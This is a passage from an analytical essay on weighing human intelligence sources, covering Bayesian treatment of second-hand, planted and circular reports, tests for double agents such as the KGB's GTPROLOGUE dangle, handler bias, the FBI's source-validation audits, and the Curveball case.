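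For a second-hand report, the inspectorate has to do the whole exercise twice, once for each person. Suppose the employee who saw the breach tells a friend, and the friend tells the inspectorate. The friend passes on 90% of such stories and, when there is nothing to pass on, invents one 5% of the time. Even with such an unusually reliable go-between, the ratio falls from 6 to about 4, and the posterior from 40% to 32%. Tucker suggests multiplying the reliabilities along the chain, so that a 0.9 link after a 0.5 link gives 0.45. This accounts for information that gets lost along the way but not for what people add, and in this example most of the fall comes from the friend's occasional inventions.

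### If someone might have planted the report

An opponent can deceive inspectors despite the five-part scheme by using a source who would pass every test. Suppose a rival government wants the inspectorate to accuse this state, and would plant a report like the employee's 30% of the time whether or not there is a breach. The inspectors cannot tell a planted report from a real one.

Of the 100 sites in breach, 60 produce a report as before, and the rival plants one at 30% of the other 40, for a total of 72. Of the 900 innocent sites, 90 produce a false report, and the rival plants one at 30% of the other 810, for a total of 333. A report is now just under twice as likely at a site in breach as at an innocent one, so it raises the probability of a breach from 10% to only about 18%.

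A more reliable source would hardly raise the posterior. Even if the employee reported every real breach and never raised a false alarm, the possibility of a plant would keep it at 27%. So once planting is plausible, the inspectors gain more from finding out how the report reached them than from learning more about how observant or honest the employee is.

### A second source, or the same one twice

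Leaving planted reports aside, suppose a second employee of the same quality also reports the breach, without any contact with the first. The odds of 6 to 9 go up by another factor of 6, to 36 to 9, and the probability rises from 40% to 80%. If the second employee only repeated what the first had told them, the second report would have arrived whether or not the breach was real, so its ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 40%.

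A chance that the second employee was repeating the first reduces the gain from the second report by more than that chance suggests. A 10% chance of repetition lowers the posterior from 80% to 69%. A 50% chance lowers it to about 49%, which removes most of the gain.

Analysts call it circular reporting when one claim arrives by several routes and readers take it for several claims. It can happen without anyone lying. The employee tells a campaign group, which tells two governments and a journalist. One government informs the inspectorate, the other shares the story with an ally that also informs the inspectorate, and the newspaper prints it. If the inspectors count three independent sources with a ratio of 6 each, they reach 96%, but the correct figure is at most 40%. The repetition is hard to notice because each service follows good practice by removing the source's name to protect them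 and rewriting the account in its own words, which also removes the phrases that would have shown that the reports matched. An officer who was wrongly certain about where these reports came from could give any of them a 1 under the NATO definitions.

Independence is harder to establish than truthfulness or access because it depends on everyone the source has been in contact with. A source can prove access with a staff pass, but cannot easily prove never having heard the same rumour as someone else, and may not remember where a belief came from. Zlotnick, a CIA analyst who took part in the agency's trials of the method, also points out in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* that two items of evidence can be independent if one hypothesis is true and dependent if the other is. If a reported breach is real, for instance, two employees may each have seen it, but if it isn't, both reports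 may come from the same canteen rumour.

Tucker defines sources as independent when no information passes between them, so one source can influence another without making them dependent. He describes an investigator questioning several witnesses who have sworn secrecy. The investigator persuades one to talk, then tells the others that someone has talked, without revealing what that witness said. The first testimony causes the others, but they are still independent under Tucker's definition.

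To check whether reports are independent, Tucker would trace each one back towards its origin and look for places where the chains could have crossed. Phone records and travel can show whether two people were in touch. Sources who dislike each other are less likely to have compared notes. Small contradictions and differences in technical vocabulary suggest separate origins, unless someone added them on purpose. He also warns that when a single source claims to speak for a network, the network may not exist, as in Graham Greene's novel *Our Man in Havana*. He thinks tracing the testimony about Iraq's weapons in this way would probably have led analysts back to political organisations in the West.

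### Why an unlikely detail is strong evidence

Tucker has a good example of how much it matters that sources are independent. An analyst wants a seven-digit number from a source who cannot remember it, and asks the source to blurt out a guess. That guess alone is nearly worthless. But if a second source who has had no contact with the first blurts out the same seven digits, the chance of a coincidence is one in ten million. The analyst still has to rule out other explanations, such as both sources half-remembering the number of a taxi firm. Once those are ruled out, the analyst has the number, even though neither source believed their own guess.

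The same happens on a smaller scale with the two employees. Suppose the site has twenty buildings and both employees place the breach in the same one. If the breach is real, they would both name the right building. If each has made the story up and picked a building at random, they would agree only one time in twenty. Their agreement raises the combined ratio from 36 to 720 and the probability of a breach from 80% to nearly 99%. Agreement on a yes-or-no question is weaker evidence, because two people answering at random will agree half the time. With eight people answering at random, the chance that they all agree falls below 1%.

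Sources who invent a report rarely choose details at random, however, and two of them might both name the building with the new fence. People with the same interest may also tell the same falsehood without ever having met. Tucker's example is the Maronite Christians who assured Israel before its 1982 invasion of Lebanon that the population would welcome its soldiers. Agreement between sources counts most on details that a liar would not think of and that do not help the sources' cause.

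Detail from a single source doesn't make a claim more likely to be true. "There is a breach in the basement of building nine" is less likely to be true than "there is a breach somewhere", because more has to be right. Fraudsters supply detail because listeners associate it with truth, and Curveball supplied a great deal of it.

It is less clear whether agreement should also improve the inspectors' opinion of the sources themselves. *Credibility Models* (Twardy et al., 2007) describes a system that also treats every report as evidence about the source's objectivity, competence and truthfulness. Tucker calls it a fallacy to raise a source's reliability grade because others agree, since an opponent can easily produce several bad sources who back each other up. Both positions seem defensible, depending on whether the inspectors have established that the sources are independent. If they have,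 agreement on an unlikely detail suggests that both sources know what they are talking about. Without that check, raising the grades could give an opponent's planted sources more credibility.

### The objection that the numbers are guesses

The 60% and the 10% are one analyst's guesses, and another analyst would have guessed differently. Zlotnick replies that analysts who write in words disagree just as much, and that their disagreement is "no less serious for being implicit". This seems true of letter grades too, which Irwin and Mandel criticised for hiding such guesses. A grade of C doesn't state a rate of false alarms, so nobody can ask the officer who gave it to justify one.

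Tucker adds that rough figures are enough when the evidence is lopsided. In the example, if the true ratio for the first report could be anywhere from 3 to 12, the posterior could range from 25% to 57%, which is not much help in deciding whether to demand an inspection. But if the ratio of 720 for the two matching reports were ten times too high, the posterior would still be 89%. So the arithmetic gives a firm answer when independent sources agree on something unlikely, while with a single report it is more useful for showing which guess the answer depends on.

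In the CIA trials, analysts supplied only the likelihood ratio for each new item, and a computer kept the running odds. Zlotnick thought this suited people better, because an analyst who assumes each hypothesis in turn has no earlier opinion to defend. He also cited research that seemed to show people judge single items better than whole bodies of evidence. He claimed only that the results justified more testing. Another CIA account, *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, describes the method's results on the Middle East, the most complex of three studies, as "less satisfying, and less impressive" than the others.

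An analyst who uses numbers can still count the same doubt twice. The 10% prior already accounts for breaches being rare. If the analyst also cuts the report's ratio from 6 to 2 because a breach seems far-fetched, the posterior falls from 40% to 18%. Zlotnick thought something similar could have happened in 1962, when Cuban refugees claimed to have seen what looked like medium-range missiles near Havana. An analyst who was sure the Soviet Union would never do anything so foolish would have doubted the refugees for that reason alone, and their reports would have done little to change his mind.

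## Testing whether a source is genuine

A source who works for the other side can send accurate reports for years, so a service that runs agents has to check the person as well as the reports. Americans call this asset validation. Reagan's *Counterintelligence Glossary* takes the official definition from a 2011 military manual, which describes it as the process of determining an asset's "authenticity, reliability, utility, suitability, and degree of control the case officer or others have". The NATO letter grade covers only reliability, and the code gives an officer nowhere to record a suspicion that someone else is directing the source.

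Someone whom an opponent directs in this way is a double agent. *Observations on the Double Agent*, Begoum's 1962 article in the CIA's journal, describes a double agent as a person who works secretly for two services and withholds important information from one on the other's instructions. Some double agents are genuine until the opponent catches and turns them, while others are dangles from the start.

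### Checking a volunteer

In the earlier example of the woman who walked into an embassy and said that a missile factory had added a night shift, the service first checks who she is and what she can see. It compares her staff pass with genuine ones, searches its files for her name, and asks for details that anyone in her job would know, such as which gate the night shift uses. Officers use the term "bona fides" for evidence of a source's identity and access. Begoum thought one or two sessions usually gave officers enough to start checking, and wanted them to hurry because "it is not possible to un-recruit a man".

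The officers also need to know how the contact came about. They would ask her why she chose this embassy and this week, and how she got past the guards. Adolf Tolkachev, the Soviet radar engineer, had good answers to such questions. According to Royden, he lived about 400 metres from the American embassy and could walk near it without attracting attention. On one approach he had noticed that high snow banks hid the CIA chief's car from the Soviet guards. An officer could check details like these by visiting the street. If the service had approached the woman first, that would be reassuring but not conclusive. Begoum describes opponents who work out which citizens a service would want to recruit, recruit them first, and wait for the service to approach them.

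Her motive is harder to check. Begoum has the officer compare the motive a source states with the one the officer infers from the source's story and behaviour. The facts behind the motive are more useful. If she says she hates the factory because an accident there killed her brother, the service can find out whether the accident happened. Her manner in the interview is probably weak evidence of whether she is genuine. Begoum thought many willing double agents resembled confidence tricksters, who are unusually calm under stress, but Tolkachev, a genuine source, also impressed the first CIA officer who met him with his calm.

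The officers then ask her some questions whose answers they already know. Satellite photographs might show that the railway siding runs along the north wall, so they ask where the trains load, mixing this in with a dozen questions whose answers they need. They might also ask about a workshop that doesn't exist, to see whether she agrees with whatever they suggest. An honest witness will get some of this wrong, so one mistake should not discredit her.

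Next they give her a task whose result they can observe. They could ask her to count the lorries leaving on Tuesday night, when a camera will also be recording them. A wrong count would suggest that she wasn't there, or was careless.

Over the following months the service compares what she supplies with what someone in her position should know. A shift clerk should know names and hours but not the composition of the rocket fuel. Too much information can be as suspicious as too little. Begoum warned officers running their own double agents never to give those agents material beyond their access, presumably because a competent opponent would notice.

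Signs of outside control often appear in the practical arrangements for meetings and communication. A controlled source may keep a hidden second channel to her real employer. She may insist on choosing every time and place, or answer difficult questions only at the next meeting, after someone has had time to prepare a reply. The service can also test her by telling her something false that would make the opponent act, then watching for the reaction through another agent. Some sources are controlled against their will. In the Second World War, some captured agents managed to signal to their own side that they were under duress, so it makes sense to agree such a signal with a source in advance.

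Testing should continue after a source passes, because an opponent can arrest and turn a genuine source at any time. A 2006 US Defense Department handbook, quoted in the glossary, says that validation continues through the life of the relationship and that clandestine sources usually require formal revalidation at intervals. Begoum also recommended rereading the whole file from time to time, since a new fact can change the meaning of an old one.

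### When officers cannot meet the source freely

Most of these steps require someone to sit down with the source. In Moscow during the Cold War, the KGB followed American officials so closely that a meeting could rarely last more than a few minutes. Intelligence officers call such a place a "denied area". The CIA and the British avoided this problem with Oleg Penkovsky, an important Soviet military source in the early 1960s. He travelled with official delegations, so they could hold all substantive meetings with him in the West.

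*Beautiful in Another Context* (Orleans, 2025) describes four checks that Paul Redmond, a former chief of counterintelligence at the CIA, listed for testing whether a source is genuine. The best is to have an agent inside the opposing service (a "penetration") who might know whether the volunteer is one of theirs. Without one, a service has to rely on the value of what the source produces, corroboration by other sources, and the circumstances of the case, especially how it began.

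The CIA used the last three on Tolkachev, and they worked. A military customer reported in March 1979 that everything he had provided agreed fully with existing photographs and intercepted communications. It also judged that the new material would hurt the Soviet Union if Washington had it. This judgment mattered more, because an opponent can easily supply facts that agree with what a service already knows.

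Orleans adds that officers in a denied area need to know the habits of the particular service they face. This is good advice, but habits can change, and in 1987 the CIA's knowledge of the KGB's habits helped the KGB deceive the agency.

### GTPROLOGUE, 1987–1990

In June 1985 Aldrich Ames, a counterintelligence officer in the CIA's Soviet division, sold the KGB the names of more than a dozen Soviet citizens who were spying for the United States. Arrests followed through 1985 and 1986, and the KGB needed the CIA to blame them on something other than a traitor. Orleans reconstructs one of the resulting deceptions from published accounts, which contradict one another in places.

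The KGB department that watched Americans in Moscow chose one of its own officers, Aleksandr Zhomov, to approach the CIA. He was 32 and spoke almost perfect English. In May 1987 he approached Jack Downing, the CIA's Moscow chief, in the last carriage of the night train to Leningrad. He gave him recent surveillance photographs of Downing and his wife, with a long note that gave his job but not his name. He supervised the teams that followed CIA officers around the city. He wrote that he was frustrated with the Soviet system, that his marriage was failing, and that he wanted to leave for America. The CIA gave him the code name GTPROLOGUE.

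The note also dictated how they would communicate. Each Friday evening Downing was to park outside one of several restaurants or cinemas and leave the car unlocked. Zhomov would get in, on the pretext of searching Downing's briefcase for the KGB, and leave documents there. If Downing had a message, he could put it in a marked envelope in the briefcase. The plan looked natural because it suited Zhomov's job, but it kept the CIA from ever questioning him in person. If Downing asked for a longer meeting, Zhomov could reply that his own surveillance teams would notice he was missing. Officers in his branch also had no work reason to travel abroad. In practice he made contact about once a month, on a Friday that Downing couldn't predict.

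In June he delivered the information that seemed to prove him genuine. He warned that the KGB was about to send the CIA a series of false volunteers to keep it too busy for real ones. Volunteers matching his descriptions began to appear in July and kept coming for several months. He also supplied a complete and accurate list of the agents the CIA had lost in 1985 and 1986, with the fate of each, but he falsely attributed every loss to brilliant KGB surveillance and careless work by the CIA and its agents.

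GTPROLOGUE had told the CIA that the new volunteers were false, but the CIA accepted them anyway because turning them away might have drawn suspicion to him. Handling them took up most of the Moscow station's time and resources. A clumsy KGB mistake then openly exposed two of them. The station seems to have attributed this to the KGB's usual poor work. It should have noticed that this conflicted with GTPROLOGUE's reports of a KGB that was almost impossible to evade.

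His rank also counted in his favour. In 1971 Burton Gerber, a CIA officer, reviewed the cases of Soviet volunteers whom the agency had turned away as false under James Angleton, its deeply suspicious counterintelligence chief. He concluded, correctly, that most had probably been genuine. He also found that the KGB had not dangled a staff officer, one of its own career employees, in any of the cases. It had good reason not to, since a staff officer who defected would take many secrets along. Over the years the Soviet division came to treat this finding as a rule of thumb, although Gerber doesn't appear to have claimed that the KGB would never dangle a staff officer. Orleans thinks Ames probably told the KGB about the rule. Ames had also told the KGB which of its earlier dangles the CIA had seen through, and at some stage he coached it on how to make its dangles more convincing.

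By 1987 Gerber was running the division, with Redmond as his deputy, and both were suspicious of GTPROLOGUE from the start. They decided to run him because he would be valuable if genuine, and if he wasn't, the CIA could learn from his reports what the KGB wanted it to believe. That was a sensible way to begin, but the second benefit depended on the CIA eventually working out whether he was genuine.

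After the first few months he never supplied anything that was certain to hurt the KGB. He claimed to have only limited access to information that should have been easy for someone in his post to get, as earlier KGB dangles had. Counterintelligence officers wanted to send him test questions, but some of their superiors worried that this would "make him mad". When questions did go through, the officers found his answers "vague or improbable". He replied to the hardest ones that he was saving his most sensitive information until the CIA had got him safely out of the country, but he never asked when that would be.

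In November 1989 Sergey Papushin, a former officer of the same KGB directorate, defected in New Jersey. He recognised a photograph of GTPROLOGUE as Zhomov, an old acquaintance. As far as Papushin knew, Zhomov was happily married and doted on his daughter. Papushin gave no sign of knowing about the operation, but his description contradicted Zhomov's stated reason for spying.

By April 1990 five people at CIA headquarters had access to the case, and they held an informal vote after each exchange with him. A majority judged him genuine in only about half of these votes. The CIA therefore decided to offer him what he said he wanted. He agreed, sent photographs, and collected an altered American passport from a hiding place in Moscow. He was to leave Russia on 10 July, travel to Estonia and take the ferry to Helsinki.

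GTPROLOGUE had not arrived by 14 July, so Mike Cline, the new Moscow chief, took the Leningrad train with his wife in case the source tried to explain himself. A man who may have been Zhomov slipped Cline's wife an angry note complaining that the false identity was too risky and saying he would have to lie low. In Leningrad, the couple saw Zhomov openly working with the team that was following them. The CIA concluded that the KGB had controlled him throughout.

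The CIA had lost a good deal of money and an escape route to GTPROLOGUE, who had also harmed at least one genuine source. In 1989 the agency discounted Sergey Fedorenko, a Soviet academic who had volunteered honestly, apparently because of GTPROLOGUE's reporting on dangles. Orleans finds no evidence that the CIA ever preferred the surveillance story to the idea of a traitor. But the KGB may only have wanted to gain time, and Ames kept spying until his arrest in 1994.

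### Why true information proved so little

A source controlled by an opponent can pass a test against known facts, because the opponent can supply true answers. Suppose the CIA had initially put the probability that GTPROLOGUE was genuine at 50%, and that a genuine officer in his post would have produced an accurate list of the arrests 90% of the time. If a dangle would have done so only 30% of the time, the likelihood ratio would be 3, and the list would raise the probability to 75%. But the KGB wanted the CIA to have the list because it contained the false explanation. A dangle on this mission would have delivered it at least as reliably as a genuine officer, so the ratio was about 1 and the probability should have stayed near 50%.

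The list's secrecy made it look like a bigger sacrifice for the KGB than it was, because the CIA had already lost those agents and could do nothing with their names. Orleans calls the campaign of false volunteers costly, and it must have taken a lot of work, but the KGB created those volunteers to be exposed. The internal KGB assessments of Downing and his predecessor, which Zhomov also passed, may have been a slightly bigger sacrifice. When a service judges whether an opponent would give something up, it should ask what the opponent loses once the service has it.

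The service also has to know how much true information the opponent is willing to give away. Begoum wrote in 1962 that the Soviets would sacrifice valuable secrets to build confidence in an important double agent. By the 1980s, according to Orleans, KGB officers were so afraid of punishment for giving away secrets that they released very little. Neither habit was safe to rely on, and an opponent that knows the tests, as the KGB did through Ames, can depart from its usual practice when that helps it most.

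Known facts are a much better test when the source doesn't know what the tester knows. In 1990 Ames warned the KGB that the CIA had a source called GTPROLOGUE, and his handler reassured him that this source would not betray him. Orleans suggests that the KGB may have compared his reports with what its own officers knew of the case to see whether he was holding anything back, a test he could not have prepared for.

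### Which tests cost an opponent most

The ratings in this table are rough judgements, but the differences between the top and the bottom are large.

| Test | What an opponent must do to pass | Cost to the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and access | Send someone who really has the job | Low, unless that person knows a lot |
| Questions with known answers | Allow true answers | Low |
| Tasks with observable results | Allow a harmless task | Low |
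| Agreement with other sources | Pass on facts the service already has | Low |
| Damaging new information | Give up real secrets, again and again | High |
| Long questioning in person | Risk a slip, or a real defection | High |
| Leaving the country for good | Hand the person over to the other side | Very high |
| An agent inside the opposing service | Hide the operation from its own staff | Depends on secrecy |

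Suppose the CIA had asked GTPROLOGUE for one secret that the KGB would have hated to lose. A genuine officer might have delivered it 60% of the time, while the KGB might have allowed it 5% of the time. Success would therefore have been 12 times as likely if he were genuine, and would have raised the probability that he was from 50% to 92%. Failure would have lowered it to about 30%. Three failures in a row would have lowered it to 7% if they were independent, but Zhomov had an explanation for refusing repeatedly. A genuine officer who had decided to hold back until he was safe would refuse every time, so the CIA learned less from each new refusal. This may be part of why the votes at headquarters were still so evenly split after three years.

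The offer of escape dealt with the excuse directly. If he had gone, American officers could have questioned him for months, and the KGB would have lost control of a man who knew its surveillance methods in detail. Passing this test does not settle everything either. Yuri Nosenko did leave, in 1964, but the CIA argued over his bona fides for ten years or more, according to Heuer's *Nosenko*. Escape also ends a genuine source's access, so a service can't use it as a routine check.

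Papushin's evidence took the CIA almost no effort to get, and the KGB would have found it hard to fake. He had known Zhomov as a colleague before the operation mattered to anyone. To protect its story, the KGB would have had to convince everyone who knew the couple, including people who might later defect, that the marriage was failing. Orleans considers the motive the weakest part of the deception. A service with little access to a source might benefit from finding people who knew the source earlier and don't know why anyone is asking.

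The demanding tests can also shut out genuine volunteers, as the CIA's "grave damage" standard nearly did with Tolkachev. The CIA did better once it dealt with him in stages. In August 1978 it left him a construction worker's dirty mitten near a telephone box, with a list of questions and secret-writing materials inside. He answered in three apparently ordinary letters, which Soviet censors seem to have opened without noticing the hidden text. The CIA arranged to meet him only after the letters had convinced senior managers that he was genuine. At the meeting he handed over 91 pages of notes on his secret work. He gave more as the CIA asked for more, whereas Zhomov's best material came in the first few months.

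## Handler bias and the units that check handlers

The officer who tests a source must be willing to ask awkward questions. That officer is usually the handler, who knows the source best and has the most to lose if the source turns out to be false.

### Why handlers overrate their sources

Promotion is the most obvious reason for handler bias. A handler who gets credit for recruiting a source this year may have moved to another post by the time anyone discovers that the source was lying. Orleans quotes Paul Redmond, the former CIA counterintelligence chief, complaining about the "refusal of officers to believe their cases could be a fabricator" or under an opponent's control, particularly when promotions were involved.

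Handlers also invest years in a case, and if a source proves false, the service has to withdraw the reports and tell everyone who relied on them. Managers share the reluctance to doubt a source, because a famous one makes the whole office look good. In the GTPROLOGUE case, managers feared offending the source with hard questions. Orleans suggests that "the hunger", case officers' wish for a spectacular coup, may have softened the scrutiny. A handler's supervisor is therefore not much of an independent check.

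Friendship is harder to guard against, because a handler has to build trust to do the job. DOJ OIG's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Management of its Confidential Human Source Validation Processes* (2019), by the US Justice Department's internal watchdog, mentions an FBI agent who repeatedly entertained at least one long-serving source at home. A headquarters official who had to help that agent had never seen such poor security in source handling.

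These pressures can do a lot of damage even when the handler is honest. Suppose a handler and an outside reviewer are both 80% sure that a source is genuine, and the source then gives four vague answers to test questions. The reviewer thinks a false source is twice as likely as a genuine one to give a vague answer. If the answers are independent, the reviewer's odds fall from 4 to 1 in favour to 4 to 1 against, or 20%. The handler finds a sympathetic explanation each time (she was tired, the question was badly worded) and stays at 80%. Each explanation may be reasonable, but if the handler always finds one, vague answers can't lower the handler's confidence in the source.

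The evidence of handler bias comes mainly from officers' recollections and inquiries into disasters. It shows that handlers sometimes overrate their sources, but not how often, because handlers who were right to stand by a source rarely face an inquiry.

### The FBI's system of outside review

The usual remedy for handler bias is a review of the case by people who do not run the source. The FBI's attempts at this are the best documented publicly, largely because of James "Whitey" Bulger, a Boston gangster who informed for the FBI for many years while committing crimes that included murder and racketeering. When prosecutors were about to charge him, his former handler, John Connolly, tipped him off, and he fled and stayed free until 2011.

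The case prompted a review of the Attorney General's Guidelines, the Justice Department's rules for FBI sources. The December 2006 version put special checks on "long-term" sources, those who had served for more than five consecutive years. By 2018 the FBI had several layers of review.

| Check | When | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| Annual report | Every year | A senior manager in the field office |
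| Enhanced review | Every five years of service | Staff at headquarters |
| Permission to keep the same handler | Every five years together | The head of the field office |
| Approval for continued use | After the enhanced review | The Human Source Review Committee, made up of FBI officials and Justice Department lawyers |
| Significant Source Review Panel | When a source matters to an important case | The field office, with headquarters asked to agree |

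The Validation Management Unit at FBI headquarters oversees source validation. The FBI set up independent validation after the case of Katrina Leung, a source on China who had a long affair with her handler. The Inspector General's 2006 review of that case described a belief within the FBI that "the field was supreme" and that headquarters played only a supporting role.

### What the auditors found in 2019

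Between 2012 and 2018, the FBI paid its sources an average of $42 million a year. By May 2019, nearly 20% of its sources were long-term, and the FBI estimated that nearly half of these long-term sources were waiting for their five-year review. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General could not verify the estimate because the FBI's computer system did not reliably show which sources had passed the five-year mark.

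The FBI had cut the headquarters staff who did this work from 213 in 2010 to 29 in 2019. For about a year one agent handled all the long-term reviews, and she told the auditors that one person could not clear the backlog. Her successor said he checked only whether the annual reports were complete. Those reports were a poor basis for review because handlers often pasted in text from the year before.

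The FBI had also stopped giving long service much weight. Under a scoring system it introduced in 2013, a source whose only risk factor was long service could not reach the top tier for review, and in 2015 the FBI removed the factor. Officials told the auditors that length of service was not a useful sign of risk. They may be right, because the auditors cited misconduct involving long-term sources but did not compare those sources with newer ones. But the FBI officials had changed the practice without asking the Justice Department to change the rule.

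The reviews that did take place were shallow. The reviewer read only one year of the file in depth, even for a source who had served for ten. The reviewer analysed what the source had contributed but did not have to corroborate it, so a liar who reported a lot could look very good.

Reviewers also told the auditors that their superiors discouraged them from writing down conclusions. One analyst could recommend a polygraph to the handler by telephone but not in the report. Several officials thought that field offices wanted to keep criticism out of the files because prosecutors may have to disclose it to the defence, and some prosecutors won't call a source whose file contains any. That is an understandable reason to leave criticism out, but the next handler then takes over the source without the warnings, and prosecutors may fail to disclose something the law requires them to because nobody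 recorded it.

The rule against keeping the same handler for too long worked no better. The FBI produced a partial list of 37 sources who had stayed with one handler for at least five years. In eight cases the records contained no reason. In the other 29 the reasons were generally the source's trust in the handler, their rapport and the source's productivity. The rule treats rapport as a danger. The FBI gave the auditors no evidence that a field office head had ever refused permission to keep the same handler.

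The Human Source Review Committee was the most effective check. Between February 2016 and November 2018 it made 414 decisions, and in about a third of them it closed the source or attached a condition, question or recommendation. It told the FBI to drop one source who was a child sex offender. It did this even though two members generally made all the decisions and the rules called for ten voting members. But the rules exempt sources who report for national security investigations or foreign intelligence, so the committee never reviews the sources most like a spy service's agents.

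The panels for significant sources produced very different results. Field offices chose which sources to submit, and an FBI official told the auditors there was "no doubt" that they avoided troublesome ones. The panels considered 718 sources and closed 39. Headquarters agreed with the field office on all of the remaining 679. If each case had carried even an independent 1% chance of disagreement, the chance of seeing none would have been about one in a thousand. Staff may have settled some disputes informally before anyone recorded them, and the panels and the committee looked at different sources, so the results are not strictly comparable. Still, the former chief of the validation unit told the auditors that he saw its job as supporting the field offices, and the figures fit that view.

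The FBI and the Justice Department accepted all 16 of DOJ OIG's recommendations and began corrective measures. That is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that practice changed. In 2013 the FBI's own inspectors had told the directorate responsible for sources to study how staff cuts affected reviews and to explain to field offices why the annual report mattered. Six years later the auditors found no evidence that it had done either.

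### Alexander Smirnov

A case that became public after the audit shows how a long-serving source can mislead people well beyond the FBI. Alexander Smirnov, a businessman who grew up in Ukraine, had been an FBI source since 2010, according to IBTimes UK's *Disgraced FBI Informant Alexander Smirnov Admits Fabricating $10M Biden Bribery Hoax*. In June 2020 he told his handler a false story about bribes of $5 million each for Joe Biden and his son Hunter. He attributed it to executives at Burisma, a Ukrainian energy company that had Hunter Biden on its board.

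The handler recorded the claim on a standard form. *Trump's DOJ Is Helping a Convicted FBI Informant Tied to Russian Intelligence* (Corn, 2026) reports that the FBI reviewed the claim and decided it had no merit. The claim conflicted with what Smirnov had earlier told the same handler about Burisma. Comparing a source's new report with the old ones takes little effort, needs no outside access and worked in this case.

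Three years after the FBI's verdict, the form reached Republicans in Congress, who made it a central part of their impeachment inquiry into Biden, although they admitted that they could not confirm the allegation. Prosecutors charged Smirnov in February 2024. He pleaded guilty that December to causing a false record and to tax evasion, and was sentenced to six years in prison.

Smirnov now wants to withdraw the plea, and the Justice Department has supported him since the change of administration. The New Republic's *Trump Quietly Tries to Free FBI Informant Who Lied About Bidens* explains that the appeal concerns the credit the plea deal promised for time he had already spent in custody. His lawyers argue that the judge never determined the credit. The judge denies departing from the deal, and in April 2025 he refused to release Smirnov during the appeal, although Smirnov has since left prison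 on furlough. *Why Is Trump's DOJ Still Helping the Russian-Linked Liar Who Smeared Biden?* (Corn, 2026) reports that government lawyers were due to argue for a new trial at a hearing in Pasadena on 17 September 2026, and the conviction still stood when the article was written shortly before that date.

The appeal is about procedure and will not reveal how the FBI managed him. If he served continuously from 2010, he should have had five-year reviews in 2015 and 2020. Corn points out that nobody has publicly investigated how he deceived his handlers for so long.

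### Requirements officers in Britain

SIS traditionally checked handlers as part of the reporting process. Handlers ran the agents, while separate staff called requirements officers judged the reports, decided whether to issue them and dealt with the readers. A requirements officer sees every report before it goes out, whereas an FBI review may come five years later. But requirements officers work in the same service as the handlers, and they must be senior enough to refuse a report that an operational chief wants to issue.

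Lord Butler's 2004 review found that this system had weakened by the time SIS was reporting on Iraq. He attributed part of the doubt over SIS's Iraqi sources to the service applying its validation procedures poorly and having too few resources for them. He also thought that officers may have trusted untried agents more than usual because sources on Iraq were scarce and ministers wanted intelligence urgently.

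The source behind the two withdrawn reports of September 2002 was one of these untried agents. Sir Richard Dearlove, the head of SIS, personally briefed Tony Blair on the source and told him that the case was still developing and the source unproven. In 2016 the Iraq Inquiry criticised the intervention because it gave added weight to a report that nobody had properly evaluated. Dearlove's warning was honest, but prime ministers do not normally hear about unproven sources from the head of the service, so the briefing itself suggested that this one was special. A requirements officer would also have needed courage to hold up the report after that.

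### When the checker distrusts everyone

The CIA had a powerful and independent checker in the 1960s, and the result was a disaster of the opposite kind. James Angleton, who ran its counterintelligence staff until 1974, was the leading believer in the "Monster Plot" theory and also thought that the KGB had penetrated the agency. Redmond judged that Angleton's staff paralysed operations against the Soviet bloc by assuming that the KGB knew of and controlled all of them. Angleton even alleged that Oleg Penkovsky was passing disinformation, though Richard Helms and other senior officers resisted him in that case.

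His followers in the Soviet division used a technique they called "mirror reading". The internal CIA study of the period found no definition in thousands of pages of their papers, but suggested that the term might originally have meant taking a defector's statement to indicate its opposite. A checker who reasons this way counts every statement, true or false, against the source, and so cannot learn from evidence any more than a besotted handler can.

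Handlers were among the believers too. Tennent Bagley had handled Yuri Nosenko and later accused him. The CIA locked Nosenko up for more than three years, which the study calls inhumane. David Murphy, the division head, had suffered years of failed operations, including an attempted recruitment in Vienna that ended with beer in his face. A colleague thought these frustrations had made him a believer. The idea of a KGB master plot was probably comforting, since it meant that nobody at the CIA was to blame for the failures.

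According to the study, senior managers could not correct the mistake because the reports reaching them were inaccurate and misleading. After years of argument among those involved had failed to settle the Nosenko case, Helms asked Admiral Rufus Taylor, who had no stake in the theory, to examine it, and accepted his recommendations.

It might have happened sooner if the accusers had written their case down properly. The CIA had no written criteria for judging whether a defector was genuine. Angleton preferred to talk, and never produced a complete report on the plot he feared. He showed all his evidence to only a few trusted people, so nobody else could test it. After he left, analysts examined his staff's files and found that they did not support his central claims. The FBI reviewers whose superiors told them not to write down their conclusions were far more cautious than Angleton, but their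 judgements were just as hard for others to check.

According to Redmond, the reaction against Angleton in the mid-1970s destroyed CIA counterintelligence, and spies inside the agency went undetected while cases under enemy control flourished. Under these conditions, he saw officers refuse to doubt their own sources. After several bad cases, the CIA began developing a formal review process, the Agent Validation System, in 1987 and introduced it in 1991.

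## Sources known only through another service

The CIA had been formally reviewing its sources for almost nine years when reports began to arrive from Curveball, an Iraqi source. Germany's intelligence service handled him, and no American handler could question him.

Curveball was a chemical engineer who wanted asylum. The American commission on weapons intelligence reconstructed his case in *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of its 2005 report. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* identified the country that held him as Germany, which the Commission did not name. German officers questioned him and sent the results to Defense HUMINT, the branch of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency that handles human sources. The Germans refused to let Americans meet him, saying that he disliked Americans and would not talk to them. They had also said several times that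 he spoke no English.

Curveball claimed that Iraq had moved its production of biological weapons onto trucks to hide it from inspectors, in a programme that began in 1995. He said he was present in 1998 when an accident killed 12 workers. Between January 2000 and September 2001, Defense HUMINT passed almost 100 of his reports to other American agencies.

The agencies grew more confident as the reports accumulated. In December 2000 they wrote that a single source suggested Iraq had made biological agents, but that they could not confirm this. By October 2001, CIA analysts judged that Iraq was still producing at least three agents. In October 2002 the National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment by the American agencies, stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. It attributed the claim about mobile facilities to multiple sources, although nearly all the evidence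 for it still came from Curveball.

### What analysts can check

Nobody at Defense HUMINT tried to find out whether Curveball was genuine. Officials there saw their office as a "conduit" and believed validation was the analysts' job. In their view, the source was validated if the analysts found the reports credible.

The Commission called this a major failure, because analysts can do only part of the work. They can judge whether a source's reports are consistent with one another, technically plausible, and credible for someone with the access he claims. Collection officers have to establish that he has that access, learn his motives, test his reliability, and make sure that no hostile service controls him.

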